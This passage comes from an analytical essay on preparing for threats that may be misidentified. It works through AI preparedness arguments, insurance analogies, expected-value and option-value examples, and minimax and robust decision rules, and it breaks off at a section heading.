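# Preparing for Future Threats That May Be Misidentified

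## The argument for preparing when the threat may be misnamed

Governments, charitable foundations and companies prepare for future threats to make disasters less likely or less damaging. Their preparations include flood walls, vaccine research, mask stockpiles, emergency laws and, more recently, research on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Nearly all of this work starts from a guess about what is coming, and the guess can be wrong. A threat has been misidentified if it does not arrive, or if it arrives in a form, by a route or at a time the plan did not assume.

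A planner who expects to make such mistakes might conclude that there is little point in preparing at all. The usual reply is that preparation can pay even so, provided enough of it helps against whatever turns up. As an argument for a funder or a government, it runs:

1. Some serious threat is likely enough to arrive within the period the planner cares about.
2. The planner may name the wrong one.
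3. Part of what the planner builds will help anyway.
4. The cost of building it is small beside the loss it would avert, even after allowing for the chance that nothing happens.
5. So preparing is worthwhile.

The first four lines are empirical, and each is checked differently. The likelihood of a serious threat is a forecast. How often planners name the wrong threat can be checked against the record where someone wrote the forecasts down. Whether the work helps anyway depends on its transfer, the share of a preparation's benefit that survives when a different threat arrives. If a stockpile would save 1,000 lives in the emergency it was built for, and saves 300 in the one that comes, its transfer is 30 per cent. Comparing cost with loss is partly a value judgement, since somebody has to decide what a life is worth in money and how much to weigh harm to people decades from now. Beyond the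 facts, the conclusion needs a rule for choosing under uncertainty and a comparison with the alternatives, because a programme can avert more harm than it costs and still be a worse use of the money than something else.

Planners can expect most of their work to carry over if they are slightly wrong about the threat, but not if they are wildly wrong. So anyone who defends preparation by stressing how unpredictable the future is must also explain why the preparation will fit a future that nobody predicted. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that capabilities governments design for one scenario rarely generalise well. If that is right, the premise that part of the work helps even if the threat is misidentified is the weakest of the four, and also the one the conclusion most depends on.

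### The argument applied to AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a case of this kind for AI in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They define an intelligence explosion as a period in which AI systems do so much of the world's research that a century's worth of technological progress happens in under a decade. They expect it to force many hard decisions close together, about new weapons, small groups that use AI to seize power, AI systems that escape human control, and the legal standing of digital minds. They acknowledge that progress could stall, and that deep learning (the technique behind current AI) could turn out to matter about as much as the personal computer did. But they put the chance of an intelligence explosion this century at better than even, and think one could quite plausibly start in the next ten years.

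They argue for acting now because much of the preparation is "low-cost when it is not needed". A world that prepares loses little if no explosion comes and gains enormously if one does. They warn against waiting for proof, which would arrive too late to leave any time to prepare, and compare the person who waits to a homeowner who first thinks of buying insurance when smoke comes under the kitchen door.

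The claim that much of their list is cheap has little support, because the one example they give is the if-then commitment, a promise to put safeguards in place if tests show that an AI system has some dangerous ability. Until a test comes back positive, such a promise costs little more than the testing. Other items on the list are more expensive or riskier. They would like to see data centres and the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries, and they raise the possibility of starting the intelligence explosion earlier so that it unfolds more slowly, which would be a mistake if they have misjudged the danger.

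Beyond the doubt about whether an intelligence explosion will happen, MacAskill and Moorhouse take up the harder case of a threat the planner never considered. They point out that decision-makers in 1925 could not have precisely foreseen the problems that a century of technology would bring, and that technologies nobody has yet imagined might make up most of what an intelligence explosion produces. They therefore favour measures that improve decision-making across many areas, such as AI forecasting tools and officials who know how to use them, as well as narrower measures that look good across many possible futures.

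*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, presents both the same reasoning and the case against it. The study comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation, and language models drafted most of its text under human direction and review. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the study argues, the harm could be severe and its cause obvious. If it arrives only in 2050, the early spending will still have bought technical staff and ways to test and monitor AI systems, all of which keep some value. The study also describes harms from preparing early, which are harder to see. Premature rules can burden small firms more than large ones and hold back defensive uses of AI, and no one can count the research that never took place. It adds that if preparing too little is assumed to be far worse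 than preparing too much, the same reasoning can be pushed to justify almost any amount of precautionary spending. This is a serious defect for a funder with a fixed budget, because an argument that justifies every precaution doesn't help in choosing among them.

A sceptical blog essay, *Shouldn’t we spend money on AGI safety, just in case?*, challenges the same point. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most human work at least as well as people do.) The essay accepts some spending as a precaution but denies that precaution favours any particular project. Suppose that people in the 1890s had rightly feared that someone would one day invent bombs able to destroy a city, and worried that one might go off by accident. They knew no nuclear physics, so they could have done almost nothing to prevent such an accident, whereas engineers in the 1940s could do a great deal. The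 essay argues that when knowledge is going to grow, it is sensible to spend a little on learning more and hold the rest back. Waiting preserves what economists call option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until one knows more.

The 1890s example is a good one, but AI is further along than the technology was then. Researchers can already test working systems, find faults in them and try out remedies. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that waiting is sometimes right. They see limited value in paying people to search by hand for new drugs if AI will soon do it far faster. They would start early where a problem will arrive before AI can help, or where the chance to act will pass before then, as it may with treaties that take years to negotiate.

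### Where the insurance comparison fails

Insurance must be in place before a loss, so a homeowner who sees smoke under the door is too late to buy it. Sometimes it must be bought well in advance. American flood policies typically take 30 days to start, according to FEMA, the federal disaster agency. If the house never burns down, that alone doesn't mean it was foolish to pay the premium.

But an insurer pays only for the perils that the policy covers. A "named perils" policy lists them, while an "open perils" policy covers whatever it does not exclude. Progressive's *What's the difference between named perils vs. open perils coverage?*, an insurer's guide for customers, gives flood as an example of a general exclusion. FEMA warns that many American homeowners find this out too late. They have paid for insurance, suffered a disaster and received nothing. A planner who named the wrong threat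 is in the same position if the work does not help with the actual one. The comparison with insurance therefore supports buying protection against a known peril that may not strike, but not the claim that protection against one peril helps with another.

Some of the other differences between insurance and preparedness favour the planner. Insurance moves a loss from one party to another. *Homeowners Insurance*, a guide from the NAIC, the association of American insurance regulators, explains that the insurer shares the cost above the deductible, which is the part the owner bears. Preparedness aims to make the loss smaller. And no contract limits what a laboratory or a trained emergency team may work on. An exclusion clause cuts off payment completely, whereas a hospital ward for influenza patients can take in burns patients, well or badly depending on its staff and equipment. But insurers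 can set premiums from records of many house fires, and nobody has a record of intelligence explosions. A first-aid kit may be the closer comparison, because it is some use for many injuries, though it cures few of them, and its owner need not predict which one will happen.

### Five ways to be wrong

Planners can go wrong in at least five ways, which differ in how much of the work survives.

- No event comes. AI progress slows, for instance, and the intelligence explosion never happens. The preparation protects nobody, and what remains is any everyday use that people find for it.
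- A variant of the expected event comes. British planners put an influenza pandemic at the top of their risk register and then met Covid-19, which people without symptoms could spread.
- A different kind of event comes. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 scenarios in a set that American emergency planners used concerned terrorism. A country that built only for those 12 would meet a severe earthquake with much of the wrong equipment.
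- The event comes at another time. An agency hires specialists to test the AI systems it expects in 2030, and the systems arrive in 2050, or next year.
- The preparation itself does harm. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss a proposal to merge all AGI development into a single project, so that rival developers stop cutting corners on safety. The merger could also put dangerous power in the hands of whoever runs the project.

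A mistake about timing damages some preparations more than others. Masks expire and specialists find other jobs, but a published method can remain usable for decades. Preparation can also cause harm, even when the planner has named the threat correctly. The numbered argument leaves this harm out, so its conclusion holds only if the harm is small or the planner has already counted it against the preparation.

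### Prevention and preparedness, specific and general

Prevention makes a harmful event less likely, as checking the wiring does for a house fire. Preparedness is action taken in advance to reduce the harm if the event happens, such as fitting a smoke alarm. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on AI models that anyone can download and modify, makes a similar distinction. It argues that governance reduces risks at their source, but that societies also need detection and defence because no safeguard stops every misuse. The distinction matters when a threat may be misidentified, because prevention usually requires knowing the cause, while some preparations help against several threats. A second exit, for example, is useful in both a fire and a gas leak.

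Threat-specific preparation targets one named threat, such as developing a vaccine against a particular virus. General preparation, such as keeping spare hospital beds or reserve funds, aims to help against many threats, including ones nobody has named. General preparation is meant to transfer more widely, but whether it does depends on which threat arrives. A stockpile intended for all emergencies may suit only two, and narrow research sometimes proves useful in ways its funders didn't plan. A measure that helps a little against every threat may also do much less against the actual one than a specific measure that happened to be right.

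Choosing between the two would be mostly arithmetic if planners knew the odds. Often they face deep uncertainty, meaning that people do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model linking actions to outcomes. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, an introduction to methods for such cases, also includes disagreement about how to value the outcomes in its definition. It recommends looking for a robust choice, one that does acceptably well across many possible futures, though it may be best in none. Governments often plan instead around a reasonable worst-case scenario, the severe but plausible version of a risk, which ties the plan to whatever features the scenario's writers chose. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to adopt capability-based planning for AI, which means working out what they must be able to do across many scenarios instead of preparing for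 the most likely one.

### Broad and targeted efforts

Philosophers have argued over a more general version of this choice. Beckstead's doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), distinguished broad from targeted attempts to influence the long-run future. A targeted attempt aims at a fairly specific effect, such as stopping an asteroid from hitting the Earth. A broad attempt, such as better education for talented young people, relies on benefits that spread from person to person in ways nobody can foresee. Beckstead placed these on a spectrum, with teaching children to be good stewards of the future somewhere between them. In a July 2013 talk, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, Beckstead contrasted work on specific pivotal challenges with work that raises humanity's capacity to deal with a wide range of them.

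Beckstead's spectrum differs somewhat from the one from general to threat-specific preparation. Spare hospital capacity is general because it is useful both in an epidemic and after an earthquake, but it is quite targeted compared with educating the young. *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, distinguishes two things that "broad" can mean: how many causal paths lead from an action to its intended effect, and how many steps each path has. Promoting peace might lower the risk of catastrophe through countless long paths, while a bed net saves lives through a single short one. Having many paths is valuable to a planner who may have named the wrong threat, because some may still work if others fail, whereas extra steps mostly make the result harder to predict.

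Beckstead argues for broad work partly through a thought experiment in which someone in the year 1500 reads a story with something like a telephone in it, and resolves that people in the future should have the best possible long-distance communication. Drafting telephone designs would be useless, but becoming a teacher or resisting threats to the advance of science might do some good. According to the EA Forum entry, the philosopher Toby Ord objects that most of today's existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin) comes from technologies developed only since about the middle of the twentieth century, so targeted work now has something definite to aim at. Ord also points out that broad work already gets tens of thousands of times more money than targeted work. Much of this dispute seems to depend on how far ahead people are planning. A funder worried about the next ten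 years knows far more about what might go wrong than the reader in 1500 knew about telephones, so the thought experiment is less persuasive in that case. Beckstead wrote that no one knew how broad or narrow the best efforts were.

### The kinds of evidence

Decision theory can show what follows from given probabilities, costs and rates of transfer between threats, but those numbers must come from elsewhere. Cost-benefit studies provide some of them, most reliably for hazards that recur often enough to leave a record. Forecasting records show how often people named the right event, but only over the time horizons that have been scored. A past case can show whether and why a preparation carried over to an unexpected threat, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens, since historians and advocates tend to pick striking examples. Covid-19 allows a comparison between many countries that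 had prepared differently and met the same virus within months of each other. For AI, the record so far can show what funders' programmes have produced and who uses it, but much less about how it would perform in a large emergency.

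## When preparing for the wrong threat still pays in expectation

The usual test of whether a preparation is worth its cost is expected value, an average over everything that might happen in which likelier outcomes count for more. For each threat, the planner multiplies the probability that it arrives by the loss it would cause and by the share of that loss the preparation would avert. The planner then adds up the results and subtracts the cost of the preparation:

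V = p₁L₁a₁ + p₂L₂a₂ + … + pₙLₙaₙ − C

Here p is the probability of a threat, L is the loss it would cause, a is the share of that loss the preparation would avert, and C is the cost of the preparation. The subscripts label the threats. The value of a reflects how well the preparation transfers to each threat. It is usually lower for threats the preparation was not built for, and negative for any threat the preparation would make worse. Any everyday use, such as treating routine patients in a spare ward, lowers C.

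### A worked example

Suppose that at most one of three threats will arrive in the period the planner cares about, and that each would cause a loss of £1,000 million. The planner has thought of two of them, A and B, but not the third, which we will call the unlisted threat. A specific project is designed for A, and a general project is meant to help whichever threat arrives. Each project costs £8 million.

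| Threat | Probability | Share the specific project averts | Share the general project averts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 50% | 20% |
| B | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Unlisted | 3% | 0% | 20% |

The specific project averts an expected loss of 10 from A (0.02 × 1,000 × 0.5) and 0.5 from B, and nets 2.5 after its cost. The general project averts 4 from A, 2 from B and 6 from the unlisted threat, and nets 4. The general project has the higher expected net benefit even though the specific project would avert two and a half times as much loss if A arrived.

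Modest changes to the numbers alter the result:

| Change to the example | Specific project nets | General project nets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 4 |
| Planner leaves out the unlisted threat | 2.5 | −2 |
| A's true probability is 1% | −2.5 | 2 |
| General project averts only 10% | 2.5 | −2 |

A planner who counts only the threats on the list would fund the specific project and reject the general one. Half of the general project's benefit comes from a threat that nobody has described, so the ranking depends on how likely that threat is. The general project breaks even if the probability is 1 per cent and beats the specific project only if it is above 2.25 per cent. Nobody can measure this probability directly, and the closest thing to evidence is how often earlier lists missed the threat that came. An advocate of general preparation can always raise the estimate until the calculation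 favours it. Planners who don't trust any estimate need a decision rule that doesn't use probabilities.

The 20 per cent figure deserves as much suspicion. If the general project averts a fifth of the losses from A and B but does nothing against the unlisted threat, it nets minus 2, the same as if the planner had left that threat out. The specific project's 50 per cent is easier to defend, because its designers know which threat they are designing for, but the project depends heavily on one forecast. If A's probability is 1 per cent instead of 2, the project loses money on average, even though A is a real threat and the project works against it.

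Even a small chance of causing harm can cancel a project's benefit. If the general project itself had a 0.4 per cent chance of causing a loss of 1,000, perhaps through a laboratory accident, its expected gain would fall to zero.

No threat arrives in 94 per cent of cases, so either project will probably look like a waste of 8 afterwards, even if it was the right choice.

### Reducing the chance of a loss or its size

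In the example, preparation reduces the size of a loss. The economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker called this self-insurance in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972), which studied people who can also buy ordinary insurance. They called reducing the probability of a loss self-protection. Self-insurance corresponds to preparedness and self-protection to prevention, although economists often use "prevention" for both, as Courbage, Peter and colleagues do in *Prevention and Precaution*, a survey of the field.

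Threat A by itself has an expected loss of 20. A prevention project that halves the chance of A averts 10, and so does a preparedness project that halves the damage. If each costs 8, each has an expected net gain of 2. But preparedness leaves a 2 per cent chance of losing 508, which is half the original loss plus the cost, while prevention leaves a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,008, which is more than the 1,000 the planner could have lost without the project. Anyone whose main concern is the worst case should therefore prefer preparedness where it is available. Sometimes it isn't, because nobody can reduce the damage from human extinction after it has happened.

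Buying both projects would be a mistake. Together they would halve both the chance of damage and its size, cutting the expected loss from 20 to 5. That averts 15 at a cost of 16, which leaves the planner 1 worse off than with neither project. A government that approves projects one at a time can easily miss this, because each project passes when officials assess it alone.

### When waiting is better

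So far the planner has had to decide immediately. Courbage and colleagues reserve the word "precaution" for action taken on limited information that may become more complete over time. If more information is coming, the planner can also wait for it.

Acting now against A has an expected net benefit of 2. Suppose instead that the planner can wait for a perfect warning, one that always comes before A and never at any other time, and then mount a late response that also costs 8. The planner pays only in the 2 per cent of cases where A is coming. If the late response averts a share s of the loss, waiting is worth 0.02 × (1,000s − 8), which is more than 2 once s passes about 11 per cent. Waiting can therefore be the better plan even if the late response is less than a quarter as effective as early preparation. If the late response cost ten times as much, it would still need to avert only 18 per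 cent of the loss.

A good enough warning would also prevent misidentification. If the planner were always warned which of the three threats was approaching, a late response built for that threat would do better than the general project as long as it averted more than about 7.5 per cent of the loss.

Real warnings are much less reliable than this. Suppose a late response would avert 30 per cent of the loss from A. With a perfect warning, waiting is worth 5.84, but if the warning fails to come two times in three, waiting is worth slightly less than 2, and the planner should act now. False alarms would lower the value of waiting further. Some threats may also leave no time to respond, so s is close to zero even with a good warning. MacAskill and Moorhouse's homeowner, who thinks of insurance on seeing the smoke, is in that position. Much of the disagreement about whether to prepare early for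 AI is about how large s would be.

### Option value

Economists developed the theory of waiting for a different problem, whether to develop land that could not later be restored. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that the case for postponing such development is stronger when there is a chance to learn more. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version of their model, which has two periods. The owner of a piece of land can develop it in the first period, in the second or never, and development is permanent. The owner does not find out what development will be worth in the second period until that period begins.

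Suppose that developing now earns 1 this period, and that next period development will be worth either 10 or minus 6, with even odds. An owner who relies on the average expects 2 next period, and so develops at once for an expected total of 3. An owner who waits gives up the 1, but will then build only if development turns out to be worth 10. Waiting is better because it is worth 5 on average. The option value is 3, the difference between that 5 and the 2 that waiting would be worth to an owner who would build either way.

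In symbols, option value is E[max] − max[E]. The first term is the average result of choosing after the news arrives, and the second is the best average result of choosing before it. The difference is never negative, because an owner who has heard the news can still make the choice they would have made without it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result using a planned ring road that threatened public forests around Paris. Planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will take irreversible steps too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

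This rule still allows irreversible actions. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes the 1974 paper as saying that irreversibility reduces a project's benefits, which the planner then weighs against its costs as usual. If the landowner could earn 4 in the first period instead of 1, developing at once would be worth 6, which is more than waiting would be worth. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the equivalent rule for businesses, which is that they should commit only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

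Waiting also has no option value unless there is something to learn, so a planner who will understand a threat no better in ten years gains nothing by waiting until then. Guidance from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the opportunity to gather new information as a necessary condition for option value, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility.

Sometimes people can get the information only by acting. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells off California to find out whether the field is worth developing. Fisher and Hanemann agree that this strengthens the case for some development, though how much depends on how many wells it takes. They think such cases are less common than those in which separate research can provide the information. The need to learn by acting is probably more common in preparedness, since an agency that never runs an exercise will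 not find out which of its plans fail. That is a reason to run small early trials, but it gives little support to building the whole programme.

Planners can also easily misjudge which choice keeps options open. Specialised equipment is hard to repurpose, so delaying the purchase of a stockpile preserves flexibility. But the disaster may also be irreversible. If a country cuts pollution and later learns that the pollution was harmless, it can start polluting again, but it may never recover an ecosystem that it let collapse. In that case acting early preserves more flexibility, and the same theory supports it.

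### When to work on a distant threat

In July 2014 Ord applied similar reasoning to people who work on existential risk. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help, a problem Ord called nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer might learn that AI was not the main danger, that policy work was more important, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

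Other work gains from an early start. Discovering that a whole field is heading in the wrong direction is more useful the sooner it happens. People who train early can use their skills for more of their careers. An hour spent recruiting others could produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research must also be done in sequence, although Ord was least certain about how much this mattered. The resulting advice was to begin with money, political influence and committed people, which would still be useful against a different threat, and to leave most specialist research for later.

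The size of that discount depended on human-level AI being decades away. Experts surveyed at the time gave median dates of 2040 or 2050 for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI, so Ord was planning for a gap of 25 to 35 years. Twelve of those years have passed, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think an intelligence explosion may well begin within the next ten. By the nearsightedness argument, specialist work on AI should now be worth considerably more, relative to recruitment, than it was in 2014.

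*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a reason to do some specialist work early even when the threat is probably distant. If the threat does come early, only people working now can do anything about it, while many more will have the chance to work on it if it comes late. Few people will have worked on a threat that comes early, and the first efforts on a problem tend to achieve the most.

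Cotton-Barratt compared the value of a little extra work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with that of the same amount aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. Cotton-Barratt assumed that the chance of solving the problem rises with the logarithm of the total work, so going from 10 researchers to 20 helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, and the value of one more unit of work is inversely proportional to the total. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute guessed the inputs. Their median guesses were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive in the early period as in the later one, that current work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early case, and that the later problem would eventually receive ten times as much work. Their product is 3.3, so on these guesses extra work on the early case was about three times as valuable.

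A second model assumes that work done now attracts more work in future, so that effort on each problem grows exponentially. The comparison then depends on how much work people have already done on each problem. The median guess was that they had done three times as much on the later problem. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so work on the early problem is about two-thirds as valuable as work on the later one.

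The inputs came from between five and eight people, who disagreed widely. Their guesses for the tenfold ratio ran from 1.4 to 30, and at 1.4 the first model also favours the later case. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that neither kind of work beats the other by several orders of magnitude, but suspected that the early scenarios were getting too little attention, partly because people feared looking foolish. If an event really has a 1 per cent chance, then in most of the 99 per cent of cases where it doesn't happen, people will later decide that the chance was practically zero, which makes it hard to ask anyone to spend twenty years preparing for it.

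Saving resources for later also assumes they will still be available. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, which argues for spending more now, names the FTX Foundation among the philanthropic organisations crucial to funding the field. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the foundation, went bankrupt in November 2022.

### Wildavsky's case for general resources

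In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a broader argument for general resources. He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing harms, with resilience, which means learning from harms and recovering from them. He thought resilience was usually better, but accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent harm on a large scale.

Much of the case rests on how much anticipation requires people to know. As Wildavsky and Wildavsky explain in the encyclopedia article *Risk and Safety*, they must know what the harm will be, how probable it is, and which remedy would work without making things worse. Resilience depends on wealth, knowledge, organisation, energy and communications, which people can use against problems they did not foresee. In the worked example's terms, anticipation needs a good estimate of p and a high value of a for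 the named threat, whereas general resources offer a modest value of a against every threat. General resources could do this by improving late responses. If they raised the share of harm that a late response averts by 20 percentage points for every threat, they would be worth as much as the general project.

Wildavsky also thought that a society which forbids errors gives up the means of becoming safer. In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of the book, Short (1990) says Wildavsky was arguing against "trial without error", the demand that nobody try anything new until they can guarantee it will do no harm. This demand blocks the benefits of new technology, including benefits to safety. According to Short, Wildavsky would rely on anticipation only where people can predict what is coming and know what to do about it. If they lack either kind of knowledge, preventive measures may do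 more harm than good.

Wildavsky took a more balanced view in an earlier letter, *Trial Without Error* (1979), written days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He accepted that relying on resilience alone would overwhelm people's ability to respond, and argued that governments should guard against the most likely or most dangerous threats and deal with the rest as they come. For energy policy, this meant keeping a variety of sources so that a failure in one would not cripple the country.

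Short found much to agree with but thought the general preference for resilience questionable at best and dangerous at worst. Some damage may be impossible to recover from, and the review gives the example of a biosphere pushed past a threshold. Backups protect a system only if they do not all fail at once, and they may well fail together when the system's parts depend closely on one another. Companies and governments often conceal their mistakes instead of learning from them. The people harmed by an experiment are often not those who benefit from it, and a calculation of total benefits leaves this out.

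The two also disagreed about the historical record. Wildavsky argued that because society keeps getting safer while new hazards keep appearing, the safety benefits of new technology must outweigh its dangers. Short replied that many of the "new" hazards had existed before scientists discovered them, and that extensive public health monitoring, which governments undertook in anticipation of trouble, deserves some credit for lower death rates. Disease monitoring doesn't fit neatly into the book's division, because it is meant to be anticipatory but can also detect diseases that nobody expected. Wildavsky's argument works best for frequent, survivable errors, because people learn something from each one. It is much less useful for a catastrophe that could happen only once.

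### Whether it is the best use of the money

A preparation with a positive expected value is better than no preparation, but it may not be the best use of the money. The general project costs 8 and averts a loss of 12. If spending the same 8 on malaria nets or road repairs would avert a loss of 20, the general project is the wrong choice, even though its figures are correct.

The answer also depends on what the planner already has. The specific project nets 2.5 on its own, but it adds only 0.4 once the general project has removed a fifth of every loss, because there is less left to avert. The interaction can be stronger with very large catastrophes, and the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck have shown that it may be wrong to avert every catastrophe that would be worth averting by itself. If another funder would have paid for the same work, the first funder has only freed some of the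 other's money, and the benefit is whatever that money buys instead.

Some of the alternatives improve safety even though that isn't their purpose. Wildavsky and Wildavsky quote an estimate by Peter Huber that, for a 45-year-old man working in manufacturing, a 15 per cent rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. If that is right, a precaution that makes people poorer could leave them less safe overall. The estimate probably overstates the effect of income somewhat, since good health also helps people earn more. But the general point holds for any programme large enough to affect living standards.

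Beckstead defends the view that what matters most, in expectation, is the path humanity's descendants follow over the coming millions, billions and trillions of years. On this view, much of the comparison would be lopsided, because the loss from extinction is so large that a small reduction in its probability could outweigh nearly any ordinary benefit. A funder would still have to choose among ways of reducing that probability, and naming the wrong danger would be just as wasteful as before. Beckstead also acknowledges a paradox but offers no solution. The simplest assumptions that support the view imply that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, is better than any chance of a finite one. If a funder lets L grow without limit, almost any project can pass the test, and the test no longer helps the funder choose between them.

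Cotton-Barratt avoided the difficulty by comparing work on existential risk only with other such work. That is enough for a foundation that has already committed its budget to existential risk, but a government choosing between a pandemic laboratory and a school has to compare the two directly.

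## Choosing when probabilities or possibilities are missing

A planner who doesn't trust the 3 per cent chance given to the unlisted threat in the worked example can use a decision rule that does without probabilities. Such rules need only the loss that follows each choice in each possible state of the world. Keeping the example's costs and the shares of loss averted, the total losses in £ million, including the cost of the project, are these:

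| Choice | A arrives | B arrives | Unlisted threat arrives | No event | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific project | 508 | 958 | 1,008 | 8 | 1,008 |
| General project | 808 | 808 | 808 | 8 | 808 |
| Nothing | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Under the minimax loss rule, the planner finds the worst loss for each choice and picks the choice whose worst loss is smallest. Here that is the general project, whose worst loss is 808.

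The statistician Leonard Savage proposed a different rule in 1951, now called minimax regret. Regret is the gap between the loss a planner suffers and the smallest loss that any available choice would have brought in the same state. If A arrives, a planner who built the general project loses 808 but could have lost 508, so the regret is 300. The planner takes the choice whose greatest regret is smallest:

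| Choice | A arrives | B arrives | Unlisted threat arrives | No event | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific project | 0 | 150 | 200 | 8 | 200 |
| General project | 300 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 300 |
| Nothing | 492 | 192 | 192 | 0 | 492 |

Minimax regret favours the specific project. It gives a different answer from minimax loss because the two rules treat unavoidable losses differently. If the unlisted threat arrives, the planner loses at least 808 whatever they chose. Minimax loss counts the specific project's full loss of 1,008, while minimax regret counts only the 200 that a better choice would have saved. The largest savings in the table come from having the specific project when A arrives, so building it minimises the maximum regret.

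Minimax loss suits a planner who could survive a loss of 808 but not one of 1,000. Minimax regret suits a planner who will have to answer afterwards for what they could have done. Under either rule, A would count just as heavily if its chance were one in a million, which makes both rules expensive. A planner minimising the worst loss would pay up to 200 for the general project, and one minimising regret would pay up to 100 if the only alternative were to do nothing. At the example's probabilities, the project reduces the expected loss by only 12.

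Minimax loss favours general preparation here only because the table assumes that the preparation works against a threat nobody has described. If the general project were useless against that unlisted threat, its worst loss would be 1,008, and a planner following the rule would build nothing.

Regret depends on which other options are available. Suppose someone proposes another £8 million project, which averts half the loss from B and 5 per cent of the loss from A. The specific project's greatest regret rises to 450, because the new project would do much better against B, while the general project's stays at 300. The planner therefore switches from the specific project to the general one, even though they reject the new proposal.

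### Sets of probabilities

Most planners know something about how likely a threat is, even if they can't defend a single figure. *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) describes a planner who holds a set of probabilities. The planner finds the lowest expected result of each choice across the set, then takes the choice for which that result is highest. If the set contains one probability, this rule is ordinary expected value, and if it contains every possible one, it is minimax loss.

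Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from assumptions about a person's preferences. The distinctive assumption, uncertainty aversion, is that someone who is indifferent between two uncertain prospects will like a mixture of them at least as much as either one, because the mixture hedges one against the other.

Suppose the planner accepts 2 per cent for A and 1 per cent for B, but will say only that the unlisted threat has a chance of between 0 and 5 per cent. Expected losses are highest at 5 per cent, where they are 77.5 for the specific project, 72 for the general one and 80 for doing nothing. The planner builds the general project because its worst-case expected loss is the lowest. If the range stopped at 2 per cent, the figures would be 47.5, 48 and 50, and the planner would build the specific project. The choice changes when the top of the range passes 2.25 per cent, the same threshold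 as in the expected-value calculation. The planner no longer has to name a single probability for the unlisted threat, but still has to defend the top of the range.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* pairs this rule with a stricter one, under which a person prefers one option to another only if it does at least as well under every probability in the set. The specific project beats doing nothing at every probability from 0 to 5 per cent, but neither project beats the other at every probability in that range. The stricter rule therefore doesn't rank the two projects. This fairly reflects what the planner knows, but the planner still has to decide what to build.

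### Testing a plan against many futures

Conventional analysis starts with a forecast and then looks for the best response to it. Robust decision-making, which researchers associated with RAND developed, starts with a plan and looks for the conditions in which it would fail. Analysts go through four steps and usually repeat them:

1. They propose a strategy, along with the goals it has to meet.
2. They run a computer model of the strategy many times, with a different combination of values for the uncertain quantities each time, and store the results.
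3. They set a pass mark, such as a maximum cost or a maximum regret, and use statistical algorithms to find a simple description of the conditions under which the strategy misses it.
4. They revise the strategy to cope better with those conditions, and test it again.

A planner can test the general project without a computer. It covers its cost only if the chance that some threat arrives, multiplied by the share of the loss averted, is at least 0.8 per cent. If the chance is 6 per cent, the project must avert at least 13.3 per cent of the loss, and if it is 3 per cent, at least 26.7 per cent. The planner might then look for a cheaper version, since one that cost £4 million would need a product of only 0.4 per cent. People who disagree about the chance of a threat can still agree on these conditions, and then argue about whether they are met.

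Planners have used the method for problems such as water supplies and greenhouse gas emissions. It is most useful when the uncertainty is deep, there are many possible strategies and the system is too complicated to work through by hand. If the odds are well known, ordinary expected value is usually better. Analysts differ over what counts as robust. Some accept slightly worse results in the expected future so that the plan depends less on its assumptions. Others want a plan that does well against its rivals in most futures, or one that keeps options open.

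One way to keep options open is to plan a sequence of steps instead of a single project. A coastal town that expects the sea to rise but doesn't know how fast could raise its sea wall a little now, buy the land that a bigger wall would need, and build that wall only if the water reaches a set level. Planners call this an adaptive pathway. The measurements they watch are signposts, and the value at which they take the next step is a trigger. The trigger must leave enough time to act. If the bigger wall takes 15 years to build and the sea rises by a centimetre a year, work must start while the sea is still at least 15 centimetres below the level at which the old wall becomes inadequate.

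*The Use of Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty in the IPCC* (Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) traces how the UN's climate science panel has used such methods over 25 years. The methods have helped the panel include policy-relevant findings in which scientists have less confidence.

An adaptive pathway postpones some decisions until warning signs appear, so its value depends on how early and reliable those signs are. It also requires someone to have identified the threat at least roughly, since monitoring the sea level, for example, gives a town no warning of a chemical leak.

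### How likelihood comes back in

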